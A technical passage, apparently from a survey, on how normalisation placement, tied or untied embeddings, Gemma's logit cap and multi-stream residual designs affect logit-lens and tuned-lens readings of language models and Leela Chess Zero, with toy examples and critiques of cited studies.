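Kim and colleagues apply their name for Gemma 2's design, peri-norm, to OLMo 2 as well in their main text, although OLMo 2 does not normalise what its blocks read. Their appendix treats the two designs separately. It points out that normalising queries and keys does much the same job for attention as normalising the block's input, and finds similar loss and stability, with a slight advantage for full peri-norm in the two smaller model sizes. (Gemma 2 also caps its logits, which complicates its readings for a reason unrelated to where the normalisation sits.)

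Kim and colleagues compared placements by training models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, using five random seeds per design and size. Five of the 15 pre-norm runs diverged, but none of the 15 peri-norm runs did, even though both designs used the learning rate that worked best for pre-norm. Peri-norm also had the lowest average loss at every size.

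Their mathematical explanation concerns the output matrix of the last MLP. Let m be the MLP's internal activations and a its raw output. With pre-norm, the gradient is proportional to ‖m‖, so a very large activation can make it explode. With peri-norm, it is at most

4γ√d ‖m‖/‖a‖

where γ is the gain of the output normalisation. A large m usually makes a large too, which keeps the ratio under control.

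The derivation overstates the contrast because its pre-norm case feeds the stream directly into the softmax, whereas real pre-norm models normalise it first. Including that step gives a bound with the length of the stream in the denominator, the same form as the paper's post-norm bound. The training runs support peri-norm's stability better than this formula does.

### One example under three placements

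A small example with two tokens, A and B, shows how the norm's placement affects a reading. It uses an RMSNorm without a gain and the identity matrix as W_U. The hidden state starts at (1, 1), where each token has a probability of 0.50. One block then produces the raw output (10, 0), and the next produces (0, 2).

| Placement | State after one block | Probability of A | State after both blocks | Probability of A |
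|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | (11, 1) | 0.78 | (11, 3) | 0.73 |
| Reordered norm | (2.41, 1) | 0.68 | (2.41, 2.41) | 0.50 |
| Post-norm | (1.41, 0.13) | 0.78 | (0.78, 1.18) | 0.40 |

With pre-norm, each block adds its raw output to the residual stream. The evidence for A is five times as large as the evidence for B, so A stays well ahead.

Reordered norm first divides each output by its root mean square. The root mean square of (10, 0) is √50, so that output becomes (1.41, 0). For (0, 2) it is √2, so that output becomes (0, 1.41). The two writes now have the same length, so the result is a tie. Gemma's design would give the same numbers if its blocks produced the same raw outputs, because its extra normalisation affects only what a block reads.

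After one block, post-norm gives the same reading as pre-norm, because it has already done what the final normalisation would do. But it has also shrunk the stream from (11, 1) to (1.41, 0.13). The next output, (0, 2), is now longer than the stream, so adding it makes B more likely than A. Under post-norm, the order of the blocks also matters. If the two outputs were swapped, the final probability of A would be 0.77, while the other two placements would still give 0.73 and 0.50.

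The example gives all three models the same raw outputs to isolate the arithmetic, and it shows that identical raw block outputs have different effects in Llama and OLMo 2. It does not imply that OLMo 2 makes less confident predictions than Llama, because real blocks adapt to their normalisation during training. A pre-norm model could learn to produce a tie by writing (2, 0) instead of (10, 0), and a model with reordered norm could learn a larger gain for one block.

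### What a block contributes to a prediction

Researchers often divide a token's final logit among the blocks to find out which of them promoted it. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token v is

z_v = Σ_k (g_final ⊙ c_k) · w_v / RMS(h_L)

where c_k is the vector that block k adds to the stream, w_v is the token's column of W_U, and the sum also includes the embedding. Every term has the same denominator, so the terms add up exactly to the logit.

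In Llama, c_k is the block's raw output r_k. In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, the output normalisation multiplies each component by its gain and divides it by the root mean square of the whole vector:

c_k = (g_k / RMS(r_k)) ⊙ r_k

This rescaling is exact and uses only the learned gain and a number that the model already computes. Leaving it out can seriously distort the result. In the example, the two blocks appear to contribute 10 and 2 when measured by their raw outputs, but their contributions are equal under reordered norm.

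This difference is easy to miss in software written for Llama. The toolkit in *LogitLens4LLMs* records each attention block's output as the model runs. In OLMo 2, recording at the corresponding point would capture r_k before it is normalised. A simple check is to add the recorded vectors to the embedding and see whether the total equals the last hidden state.

Some studies, including *TriLens*, project a block's output on its own. Applying the final normalisation to r_k then removes the error in length, but not the effect of the gain. If a block's raw output is (3, 2) and its gain is (1, 2), the block writes a vector in the direction of (3, 4). The lens gives A a probability of 0.60 before the output normalisation and 0.43 after it, so the top token changes.

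It is also difficult to divide a block's contribution among its attention heads. Suppose the raw output (10, 0) is the sum of (6, 0) from one head and (4, 0) from another. Dividing both by 7.07 gives contributions of 0.85 and 0.57 to the first component, which correctly add up to 1.41. But if a researcher removes the second head, the raw output becomes (6, 0), which still normalises to (1.41, 0). The second head accounts for 40 per cent of the write, yet the write is the same without it. In Llama, removing the head would subtract exactly that head's contribution from the block's write.

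Output normalisation also makes it hard for a block to add nothing. A pre-norm block can output a vector close to zero at positions where it has nothing to add. Without gains, a block in OLMo 2 would write a vector of length 64 at every position unless its raw output were almost exactly zero. With gains, it can write less by placing its output in dimensions where the gain is small. The logit lens shows what the model would predict if all later blocks added nothing, which OLMo 2's blocks can hardly do.

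### How fast the stream grows

Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 passages from Wikipedia through their models and measured the size and variance of the hidden states. All three model sizes showed the same patterns:

- With post-norm, both stayed roughly constant from layer to layer.
- With pre-norm, the variance grew about linearly with depth at the start of training, but exponentially later on.
- With peri-norm, growth stayed moderate throughout training.

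The peri-norm result follows from the size of the writes. If they all have about the same variance and are uncorrelated with the stream, the stream's variance grows linearly with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* found slower growth in Gemma-2-2B than in the pre-norm Qwen3-8B-Base, which fits this pattern, although the two models differ in much more than normalisation.

The way the stream grows can affect a lens's readings even if the total growth is the same. Suppose the stream becomes 4.4 times longer in each of two models, exponentially in one and with linearly rising variance in the other. Halfway through the layers, its length is 48 per cent of the final length in the exponential model and 73 per cent in the linear one. If the later writes are at right angles to the halfway state, that state is 62 degrees from its final direction in the exponential model and 44 degrees in the linear one.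 At that depth, the lens would probably show the linear model as closer to its answer, purely because the writes differ in length.

Kim and colleagues also compared the directions of hidden states from different layers in their 400-million-parameter models. After training, these directions were most similar across layers in the pre-norm model. The researchers suggest this is probably because what each block writes becomes small relative to the residual stream.

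Normalising the writes reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If all writes have equal length and are at right angles to the stream, the fourth turns the stream by about 30 degrees and the sixty-fourth by only about 7. The learned gains can compensate by making later writes longer. Kim and colleagues found that the gains start near 1 and come to vary with depth during training. With the gains frozen at 1, the normalisation still reduced gradient spikes and gave a lower loss than pre-norm, but learned gains did slightly better.

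### Readings of OLMo-0724 and OLMo-2

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to an older and a newer OLMo model. They mainly studied how language models change during training and how closely the models' activations resemble human brain activity. To choose which layers to study, they tested saved versions of each model on multiple-choice questions and counted a layer as correct if the lens ranked the right answer first among all tokens.

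In each model, accuracy rose sharply at some point in training, but only in the later layers. The researchers also trained probes, which are linear models that relate the correct answer to the activity of neurons in the MLP blocks without using W_U. The table gives the layers where each method showed the rise. All three models have 32 layers.

| Model | Placement | Normalisation | Vocabulary | Logit lens | Probes |
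|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-0724 | Pre-norm | LayerNorm, no gain | 50,304 | 28–32 | 25–32 |
| OLMo-2 | Reordered norm | RMSNorm | 100,352 | 22–32 | 19–32 |
| LLM-jp | Pre-norm | RMSNorm | 99,584 | 20–32 | 19–32 |

Under the lens, correct answers appear six layers earlier in OLMo-2 than in OLMo-0724. LLM-jp, a Japanese and English model based on Llama 2, is evidence against the new placement of normalisation being the cause, because it is pre-norm like OLMo-0724 and its correct answers appear even earlier than OLMo-2's. OLMo-2 and LLM-jp also share features that OLMo-0724 lacks, including RMSNorm and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The models differ in training text and in amount of training, which ranges from about 1.3 trillion tokens for LLM-jp to 3.9 trillion for OLMo-2, and three models are too few to separate these causes.

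The probes help answer the separate question of whether the gap between the two OLMo models comes only from the readout. They bypass the output stage and also place the rise six layers earlier in OLMo-2, so OLMo-0724 probably does form its answers later, and the lens is not simply failing to decode its middle layers. However, Nakagi and colleagues give no numerical threshold for these ranges, so a difference of one or two layers means little.

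Their description of the lens mentions the unembedding matrix and the softmax but not the final normalisation. If the code also left it out, the error would differ between the models. Dividing a vector by its root mean square never changes which token ranks first, but subtracting the mean or multiplying by a gain can. The omission could therefore change the top-ranked token in OLMo-0724 because the mean isn't subtracted, and in OLMo-2 because the gain isn't applied.

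### OlmPool

OlmPool, a set of 26 models, is a much better test of placement. Bertsch and colleagues built it to find out why some models handle long texts better than others after extra training on long documents. The models have between 7 and 8.1 billion parameters. Each was trained on 140 billion tokens and then on 10 billion more from long documents, with the same data in the same order and the same tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. They differ in their normalisation and in three features of attention, such as whether some layers attend only to nearby text.

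Two groups of three models break the change from early OLMo to OLMo 2 into steps. Within each group, the models have the same attention layout and, wherever their parameters match, the same initial weights. The scores are from HELMET, a collection of tests on long texts, at 32,000 tokens.

| Normalisation | OLMo 3 attention layout | Llama 3 attention layout |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 53.7 | 52.4 |
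| Pre-norm, with normalised queries and keys | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| Reordered norm, with normalised queries and keys | 47.5 | 48.5 |

Moving from the second row to the third changes only the placement. The score rises by 1.2 points in one group and falls by 2.9 in the other. Retraining a model from different initial weights shifts long-text scores by an average of 7.7 per cent of the range across OlmPool, or about 2 points on HELMET, so neither difference is clear evidence that placement has an effect. Normalising queries and keys had a large effect in the OLMo 3 layout, lowering the score by 7.4 points.

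Across OlmPool, models with normalised queries and keys also spread their attention more evenly and attended less to the first 100 tokens of a text. Their attention blocks therefore gather different information, which could change layerwise readings even if the placement of the normalisation stayed the same. OLMo 2 introduced both changes together, so comparing it with OLMo-0724 cannot separate their effects.

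Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) has released the models on Hugging Face, with 38 checkpoints per model from before and after the training on long documents. Bertsch and colleagues analyse attention and test scores but do not project hidden states onto the vocabulary, so their paper does not show how the placement affects a lens.

Running the logit lens on the second and third rows of the table would answer that directly. Four pairs of OlmPool models differ only in their initial weights, which gives a way to estimate the noise. If the curves of two such models differed as much as those of a pre-norm model and its reordered counterpart, the placement would not explain the gap. However, no OlmPool model uses Gemma's design, and all of them were trained on far less text than OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The gains in particular might still change with further training.

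## Tied, untied and capped output layers: OLMo-1B, Qwen and Gemma

The Allen Institute for AI changed OLMo's output layer as well as its normalisation. OLMo-1B, released in February 2024, has tied embeddings like GPT-2's, while OLMo-1B-0724, released in July 2024, has separate input and output matrices. The logit lens uses the same formula in both models, but its readings in the first layers mean different things.

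### Where the curve starts

In a tied model, projecting the bare embedding normally returns the token just read, as it does in GPT-2. In an untied model, it may return a different token. Suppose token B always follows token A. The model has two-component hidden states, an RMSNorm without a gain and the identity matrix as W_U. If the embeddings are tied, A's embedding is (1, 0), and the lens gives B a probability of 0.20 before the first layer. If they are untied, training can set A's embedding to (0, 1), and the lens gives B 0.80. Both embeddings identify the input token equally well, and both models can end with the same prediction.

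Lopardo and colleagues measured how closely the input and output matrices of untied models agree by taking the cosine between each token's input and output vectors and averaging over the vocabulary. The average was 0.012 for OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 for Pythia-2.8B. Two random vectors of Pythia's length, 2,560 numbers, typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. On average, a token's embedding gives that token no advantage at the output, so the input token's absence from an early-layer projection of Pythia does not show that the model has erased it.

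### Which models tie

Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. In Pythia-70M, the two embedding matrices hold 73 per cent of all parameters, and tying them would cut the total from 70.4 to 44.7 million. In Pythia-2.8B, tying would save less than 5 per cent. Several families therefore tie only their smaller models. The table draws on Lopardo and colleagues and on Shravan's *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). The Gemma entries also draw on Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) and the documentation of fairseq2, a model library from Meta.

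| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All sizes | |
| Pythia | | All sizes |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724, OLMo-7B, all of OLMo 2 and 3 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B and larger |
| Gemma | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B) | |
| DeepSeek | | V3 |

Researchers studying how layerwise readings change with model size can easily compare tied with untied models without mentioning it. Qwen3-8B has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but it also has untied embeddings, while the smaller model's are tied. Liu's comparison of Llama-3.2-1B with Pythia-1B also involves a tied model and an untied one, which is another reason not to attribute the difference in their curves to any single feature.

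One recent design fits neither column. *onóna* (2026) describes a model with two tables, A and B, that uses their average as its input embedding. If h is the hidden state after the final normalisation, the model predicts

p = g softmax(h Aᵀ) + (1 − g) softmax(h Bᵀ)

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input token. There is no single W_U to project onto, so a lens would have to run both projections and mix them.

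### What a shared matrix learns

A tied matrix serves as both the input and output matrix. To find out which role shapes it more, Lopardo and colleagues compared it with the separate input and output matrices of a similar untied model. Separately trained models use unrelated coordinates, so a direct comparison gives cosines near zero. The researchers therefore fitted a map between each pair of matrices before taking the cosines, first using a pure rotation and then an unrestricted linear map.

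| Matrices compared | OLMo-1B pair, rotation | OLMo-1B pair, linear | GPT-Neo and Pythia, rotation | GPT-Neo and Pythia, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied and untied output | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Tied and untied input | 0.420 | 0.525 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

(The paper's text gives 0.440 for Pythia's input and output matrices after a linear map, but its own table has 0.518.)

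The tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix in every column. For OLMo, a rotation alone removes most of the difference between the tied and untied output matrices, so tokens have much the same relative positions in both.

Another test counts how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours two matrices have in common. It needs no fitted map, so it also works for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose hidden states differ in length. The tied Qwen3-4B matrix shared 71 per cent of its neighbours with the larger model's output matrix and 37 per cent with its input matrix. For OLMo, the corresponding shares were 73 and 50 per cent. GPT-Neo's matrix shared only 41 per cent with Pythia's output matrix and 37 per cent with its input matrix, while Pythia's own two matrices shared 61 per cent, so the differences between these two models evidently mattered more than the difference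 between input and output.

These results suggest that a tied W_U works as an output matrix in much the same way as an untied one, so tying alone gives little reason to distrust projections from late layers. Tying mainly compromises the input embeddings, because the first layer receives vectors suited to scoring output tokens.

### Why the output role dominates

The gradients suggest a reason. Let ĥ be the normalised final state at one position. The gradient of the loss with respect to token v's output vector is

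(p_v − y_v) ĥ

where y_v is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. Every position in the training text therefore adjusts the output vector of every token, directly from the loss. A token's input vector receives a gradient only where that token occurs, and the signal first has to travel back through all the layers.

In three untied models, the output matrix moved further from its starting values during training than the input matrix did. After 20,000 steps, the output vectors of OLMo-1B-0724 had an average cosine of about 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. In OLMo-7B, the averages were 0.38 and 0.75 after 50,000 steps. Pythia-1B showed the same pattern, and much of the change in its output matrix came before the first checkpoint that the researchers compared with the starting values.

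Lopardo and colleagues then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients that reach the shared matrix from the input and output sides. During the first 1,000 steps, about 70 per cent of the total gradient norm came from the output side.

To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained another copy with the input gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, the shared matrix's cosine similarity with the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity with the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the predicted direction but small. If the output side originally contributed 70 per cent of the total gradient and the input side 30, multiplying the input gradient by five would raise the input share to about 68 per cent. The shared matrix was still much more similar to the output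 matrix, so the relative size of the gradients probably explains only part of the effect. With only one run per setting, it is also hard to tell how much of a change of 0.006 is due to chance.

Altering the gradients had no clear benefit. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 35.7 to 36.6, while some of the other benchmark scores rose and others fell. The experiment compared matrices and test scores, so it does not show whether rebalancing the gradients would make early layers easier to read.

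### The tuned lens on tied and untied models

Lopardo and colleagues also trained tuned lenses on three pairs of models. A tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer. The table gives the approximate KL divergence between the lens's prediction at the input layer and the model's own output.

| Tied model | Divergence | Untied model | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 bits | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 bits |
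| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 bits | Pythia-2.8B | 7 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 bits | Qwen3-8B | 12 bits |

The gap narrowed with depth in all three pairs, though for GPT-Neo and Pythia it first grew to about 15 bits. Their curves began to meet around layer 10 of 32, and the Qwen3 curves around layer 10 of 36. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of a tied model contribute less effectively to the residual stream, though they acknowledge later layers may make up for it.

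The largest figures raise a problem that the paper does not discuss. A lens that gave every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability would have a divergence of

log₂ V − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's prediction and cannot be negative. Qwen3 has about 152,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would score at most 17.2 bits. The trained lens for Qwen3-4B scored 25. GPT-Neo's 17 bits also exceed its limit of 15.6.

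A lens that does worse than uniform guessing has probably not finished training. Incomplete training may also explain the tuned lens's early readings of Mamba, another tied model. In a tied model, the lens starts training with nearly all its probability on the input token, and the tied and untied lenses trained for the same number of steps. Tied embeddings may therefore raise the divergence by slowing the lens's training, even if the early hidden states contain just as much information. Both Qwen3 curves also rise again in the last layers, where a well-trained lens should come close to the model's output.

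The OLMo figures are below the uniform limit, so they are better evidence. A stricter baseline would be a lens that always returns the model's average output. If this baseline's divergence were about 7 bits in OLMo-1B, the tied lens would be doing worse than a lens that ignores the hidden state.

The models in each pair also differ in ways other than tying. The two OLMo-1B models were trained on different versions of the Dolma text collection. GPT-Neo runs attention before the MLP, while Pythia runs them in parallel. Qwen3-8B is twice the size of Qwen3-4B, and their training data are not public. All three pairs show the same pattern despite having different confounds, which supports a link between tying and harder-to-read early layers, but these comparisons can't reliably establish how large the effect is.

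### Three details of Gemma's output

Gemma ties its embeddings, but a lens written for Llama will still give incorrect readouts on it. *JLence*, an open-source project that tests layerwise readouts on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, exactly reproduced Gemma 2's final logits after its code handled the model's scaled embedding, unusual way of storing the gain, and cap on the logits.

Before the first layer, Gemma multiplies each token's embedding by √d, where d is the length of the hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304, so the factor is 48. The lens's normalisation removes this factor from a bare embedding, so the reading there doesn't change. But the factor matters when rebuilding the residual stream from its parts. Suppose a token's stored embedding is (0.1, 0) and the first block adds (0, 2). With the factor, the state is (4.8, 2), and the toy model's lens gives token A a probability of 0.68. Without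 it, the state is (0.1, 2), and the probability is 0.21.

Gemma 2 also stores each normalisation gain as its difference from 1:

Norm(x) = (1 + w) ⊙ x/RMS(x)

Gemma 2 adds 1 to each stored weight, so a stored weight of −0.5 means a gain of 0.5. Code that multiplies by the stored weight directly would reverse the sign of that component, and would delete any component whose stored weight is zero. Gemma 4 goes back to storing the gain itself, as the code in *modeling gemma4* shows. Adding 1 to Gemma 4 gains of (1, 3) would wrongly give (2, 4), changing both the size of the logits and the balance between components. A developer's post on the Hugging Face forum, *Contributing Gemma 4 support and ONNX export optimizations*, warns of scaling errors from applying the Gemma 2 rule to Gemma 4.

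### The logit cap

Gemma 2's last step before the softmax squeezes every logit z into the range from −30 to 30:

capped z = 30 tanh(z/30)

Capping leaves small logits almost unchanged but compresses large ones. Logits of 40 and 20 become 26.1 and 17.5. Their order stays the same, but the gap falls from 20 to 8.6, and the odds favoring the first token fall from about 485 million to one to about 5,500 to one.

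Logits of this size are normal in Gemma 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured the uncapped logits of the two answer tokens in a range of language tasks, using states halfway between the final hidden states of two prompts. The median absolute value was 1.4 times the cap, or about 42. The cap's slope there is only 0.22, so a small difference between two logits near that value shrinks to about a fifth of its size.

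Tanyel and Ayvaz also removed the cap, keeping the weights and hidden states the same, to test how well a linear approximation predicts the effect of changing the last hidden state. With the cap, Gemma 2 stood apart from the other large models on five measures. Removing it brought three of these within the other models' range and the other two much closer. Differences in Gemma 2's capped logits are therefore not on the same scale as differences in Llama's logits.

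The cap also breaks a rule that holds for the other models, that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| Uncapped logits of A and B | Probability of A without the cap | Capped logits | Probability of A with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 0.95 | 4.95 and 2.00 | 0.95 |
| 45 and 42 | 0.95 | 27.15 and 26.56 | 0.64 |

Lad and colleagues rely on this rule in preprocessing, when they subtract the average over the vocabulary from each row of W_U. In a capped model, that step would change the probabilities.

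The cap can also change the shape of a layerwise curve. If early states match W_U poorly, their logits are small and the cap barely changes them, while later states with large logits lose much of their apparent confidence. Leaving out the cap doesn't solve this, because Gemma 2 was trained with it and the uncapped probabilities are not the model's predictions. The last-layer check would detect a missing cap if it compared probabilities, but not if it compared only the top token.

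### Which Gemma versions keep the cap

Google has removed the final cap and brought it back.

| Version | Final cap | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 30 | 1 + stored weight |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 1 + stored weight |
| Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B) | 30 | Stored weight |

The entry for Gemma 3 comes from *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B*, a page of Google's library documentation, and the cap for Gemma 4 comes from fairseq2. Gemma 2 has another cap, of 50, inside its attention blocks, which affects what the blocks compute but is not part of the readout.

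Gemma 4 also multiplies the whole hidden state by a learned number at the end of each layer, which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a way to keep activations within the range of 16-bit arithmetic. As long as this number is positive, the final RMSNorm cancels it, and the lens still shows what the model would predict if later blocks added nothing. But the recorded block outputs no longer add up to the last hidden state unless each is multiplied by the numbers from its own layer and every later layer.

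The two smallest Gemma 4 models also have per-layer embeddings, which feed information about the input token into every layer. In E2B these hold 2.34 billion parameters, compared with 400 million in the main embedding matrix. A strong trace of the input token halfway through E2B could therefore come from that layer's own embedding table rather than from the main embedding matrix.

### Quantities that survive the cap

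The tanh function always increases, so capping cannot change the order of the tokens. The top token, the rank of the correct answer, the overlap between two lists of top tokens, and accuracy in choosing between two labels all stay the same. The one small exception is that rounding can produce ties. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, logits of 60 and 59 are distinct before capping, but both round to 28.875 afterward.

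The cap changes probabilities, logit differences, entropy and KL divergence. In the example with logits of 45 and 42, it raises the entropy from 0.28 to 0.94 bits. It can also change the layer at which a probability first passes a threshold such as 0.5, even if it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged at every layer.

Ranks have limits too, because a wrong gain can reorder the tokens and because tied and untied models have different starting points. Vocabulary sizes also differ, at about 152,000 tokens in Qwen2.5 and 256,000 in Gemma 2.

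*JLence* gives an example of comparison by rank, using a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-7B, which is untied and uncapped, the logit lens ranked "Paris" between 50,000 and 120,000 in the middle layers, and the word became readable only around layer 22 of 28. In Gemma-2-9B, which is tied and capped, the rank ranged from 4,000 to 150,000, and "Paris" emerged at layer 31 of 42. The cap cannot have caused Gemma's poor ranks, and tied embeddings did not prevent them. One prompt is not enough to show which model finds the answer earlier, but the middle layers of both often ranked the correct answer in the lower half of the vocabulary.

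## Post-norm and multi-stream models: no single sum to project

In GPT-2, Llama, OLMo 2 and Gemma, a logit lens can project the residual sum accumulated up to any layer. Post-norm models have no plain sum, because they rescale the whole stream after every addition. Some models released in 2026 keep several residual streams, or have each block select from the outputs of earlier blocks. A lens can still work on all of these designs, but building one requires choices that do not arise with Llama.

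### How later normalisations change earlier writes

Take a post-norm model with two blocks and an RMSNorm without a gain. The stream starts at h₀, the blocks add u₁ and u₂, and the normalisations divide by r₁ and r₂. The final state is

h₂ = (h₀ + u₁)/(r₁r₂) + u₂/r₂

The divisor r₂ depends on u₂, so the second write changes the size of the first. In a pre-norm model, later writes cannot do this.

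The shrinkage compounds with depth. If every write is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, each normalisation multiplies the earlier contributions by 1/√2. After 30 normalisations, the starting vector keeps 0.003 per cent of its original size. Leela Chess Zero, the post-norm chess network, limits this loss by multiplying the stream by about 2.34 before each addition, a method called DeepNorm. With writes of the same length as before, the starting vector would keep about 8 per cent of its original size after 30 normalisations.

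### A logit lens for Leela

Leela treats a chess position as 64 tokens, one per square, and processes them in 15 layers. Instead of an unembedding matrix, it has a policy head that combines the final states of all 64 squares into a probability for every legal move.

To read an earlier layer, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* sets the outputs of all later attention and MLP blocks to zero and lets the rest of the network run. Each remaining step is then

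h ← g ⊙ (h − μ)/σ

The mean and standard deviation come from the altered state, not the original run. The normalisation cancels the DeepNorm factor here. The last state goes through the policy head as usual.

This chain would be equivalent to a single normalisation if it had no gains, but gains can change the result greatly. Suppose a toy model has two tokens, A and B, an identity output matrix and an RMSNorm with a gain of (1, 1.1) after every block. Projecting the state (1, 1) through one normalisation gives B a probability of 0.52. If the blocks add nothing, passing the same state through the 20 normalisations in the last ten layers gives B a probability of 0.79.

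The extended lens and the pre-norm lens both show what the model would predict if the later blocks added nothing. In a pre-norm model, every reading passes through the same final normalisation, but in Leela, earlier readings pass through more learned gains than later ones. Part of the change along Leela's curve can therefore come from those gains.

### Why the biases were removed

Each of Leela's normalisations also has a bias, which the lens could have kept along with the gain. The paper justifies removing the later biases by expanding the final state into rescaled parts. In this expansion, the normalisation biases, like those of the attention and MLP blocks, are constant vectors that the later layers add. For consistency, a lens that removes what later layers add should remove both kinds of bias.

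Keeping the normalisation biases had little effect in practice, changing the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. But according to the paper, biases may help align the coordinates of different layers, much like the learned offset in a tuned lens, which would be a reason to keep them.

Removing them creates another difference from GPT-2, where the lens adds the final LayerNorm's bias at every layer. Leela's last normalisation is part of its last layer, so the lens includes that normalisation's bias only in the final reading. Every reading still includes the policy head's own biases.

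### What the readings showed

The researchers tested the readings in chess games. They matched every pair of layers from 200 openings, twice per opening with colours swapped, and always played the move with the highest probability. Elo is the standard rating of playing strength, and layers are numbered from 0.

| Reading taken after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input stage | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
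| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The rising ratings are good evidence that the readings are meaningful, because ratings measure how good the moves are, not how closely they match the final output. The ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12. Entropy stayed roughly constant throughout, so the later layers reorder the moves rather than gradually sharpening an early preference.

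The rating rises by only 89 points between layers 5 and 10, but those layers still contribute to the computation. Activation patching on puzzles showed that the landing square of the player's following move had an unusually strong influence in the middle layers. After layer 11, this influence faded as the information moved to the landing square of the immediate move. The policy head scores a move from its starting and landing squares, so it would largely miss information held elsewhere on the board.

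The full network solved 88.6 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Earlier layers had solved some of the rest, which the paper calls forgotten puzzles. In a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 63.4 per cent were still solved after the last attention block, so the final MLP often replaced the right move. The replacement was usually a quieter move, while the solution often involved a sacrifice.

To test whether a preference for safety caused this, the researchers shifted the hidden states at layer 13 to put less weight on limiting the opponent's threats. The full network then solved 71.7 per cent of the larger set. Among the 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles supports the lens's account, but recovering a puzzle doesn't by itself prove that an earlier layer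 had found the answer.

A tuned lens might have hidden these cases, since it is trained to match the final output. No pre-norm version of Leela exists, so it is unknown how much post-norm contributes to the results.

### Four streams instead of one

DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, normalises what each block reads, as Llama does, but carries four residual streams for each token. The design extends hyper-connections, a 2024 proposal for several streams with learned links between them. The models' technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the update as

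X ← BX + C F(AX)

X has one row per stream. The four weights in A combine the streams into the single vector that block F takes as input, and the four weights in C set how much of the block's output each stream receives. The 4 × 4 matrix B mixes the existing streams. The model computes A, B and C separately for each token and block. With one stream and A, B and C all set to 1, the equation becomes the ordinary residual update.

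Without limits on B, repeated mixing can make the streams explode. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the mixing matrices in a model with 27 billion parameters could together amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000. The paper's manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which DeepSeek-V4 uses, require the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1.

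Setting the later writes to zero leaves

X_L = B_{L−1} … B_{ℓ+1} B_ℓ X_ℓ

This is still four vectors, and W_U can take only one as input. Models differ in how they merge the streams. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, DeepSeek-V4 combines them with a separate learned head just before the final RMSNorm, while V4.1-Flash reuses its last block's read weights.

### Choosing how to merge

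This example shows how much the merge matters. Suppose a model has two streams, (3, 0) and (0, 2), an RMSNorm without a gain, and the identity matrix as W_U. In the one remaining mixing step, each stream keeps 70 per cent of itself and adds 30 per cent of the other. The table gives the probability of token A.

| Merge | Remaining mixing ignored | Remaining mixing applied |
|---|---|---|
| First stream only | 0.80 | 0.73 |
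| Second stream only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The average does not change because each column of B sums to 1, so mixing preserves the mean of the streams. If an mHC model averaged its streams at the output, the ordinary lens would work exactly on that mean:

lens(X_ℓ) = softmax(Norm_final(mean of the rows of X_ℓ) W_U)

DeepSeek-V4 merges its streams with learned weights instead. Averaging the streams is easy, but it does not generally give the prediction the model would make if its later blocks wrote nothing. To compute that prediction, a lens must apply the model's own merge and the remaining mixing matrices. Each matrix B depends on the streams, so it would change without the later writes. The lens could recompute B, as the Leela lens recomputes its means and standard deviations, or keep the values from the original run.

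One could also merge the streams using the next block's read weights, but those weights have no particular connection with the unembedding matrix W_U. The same is true of the next block's normalisation in Llama.

### Do the streams hold different things?

The choice of how to merge streams can matter in DeepSeek-V4-Flash because its streams differ substantially. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between them from layer 1 onwards. Blocks in the first half of the network read mostly from streams 0 and 1, and blocks in the second half mostly from streams 2 and 3. A prediction read only from stream 0 could therefore appear to stop changing halfway through the network just because later blocks rely on other streams.

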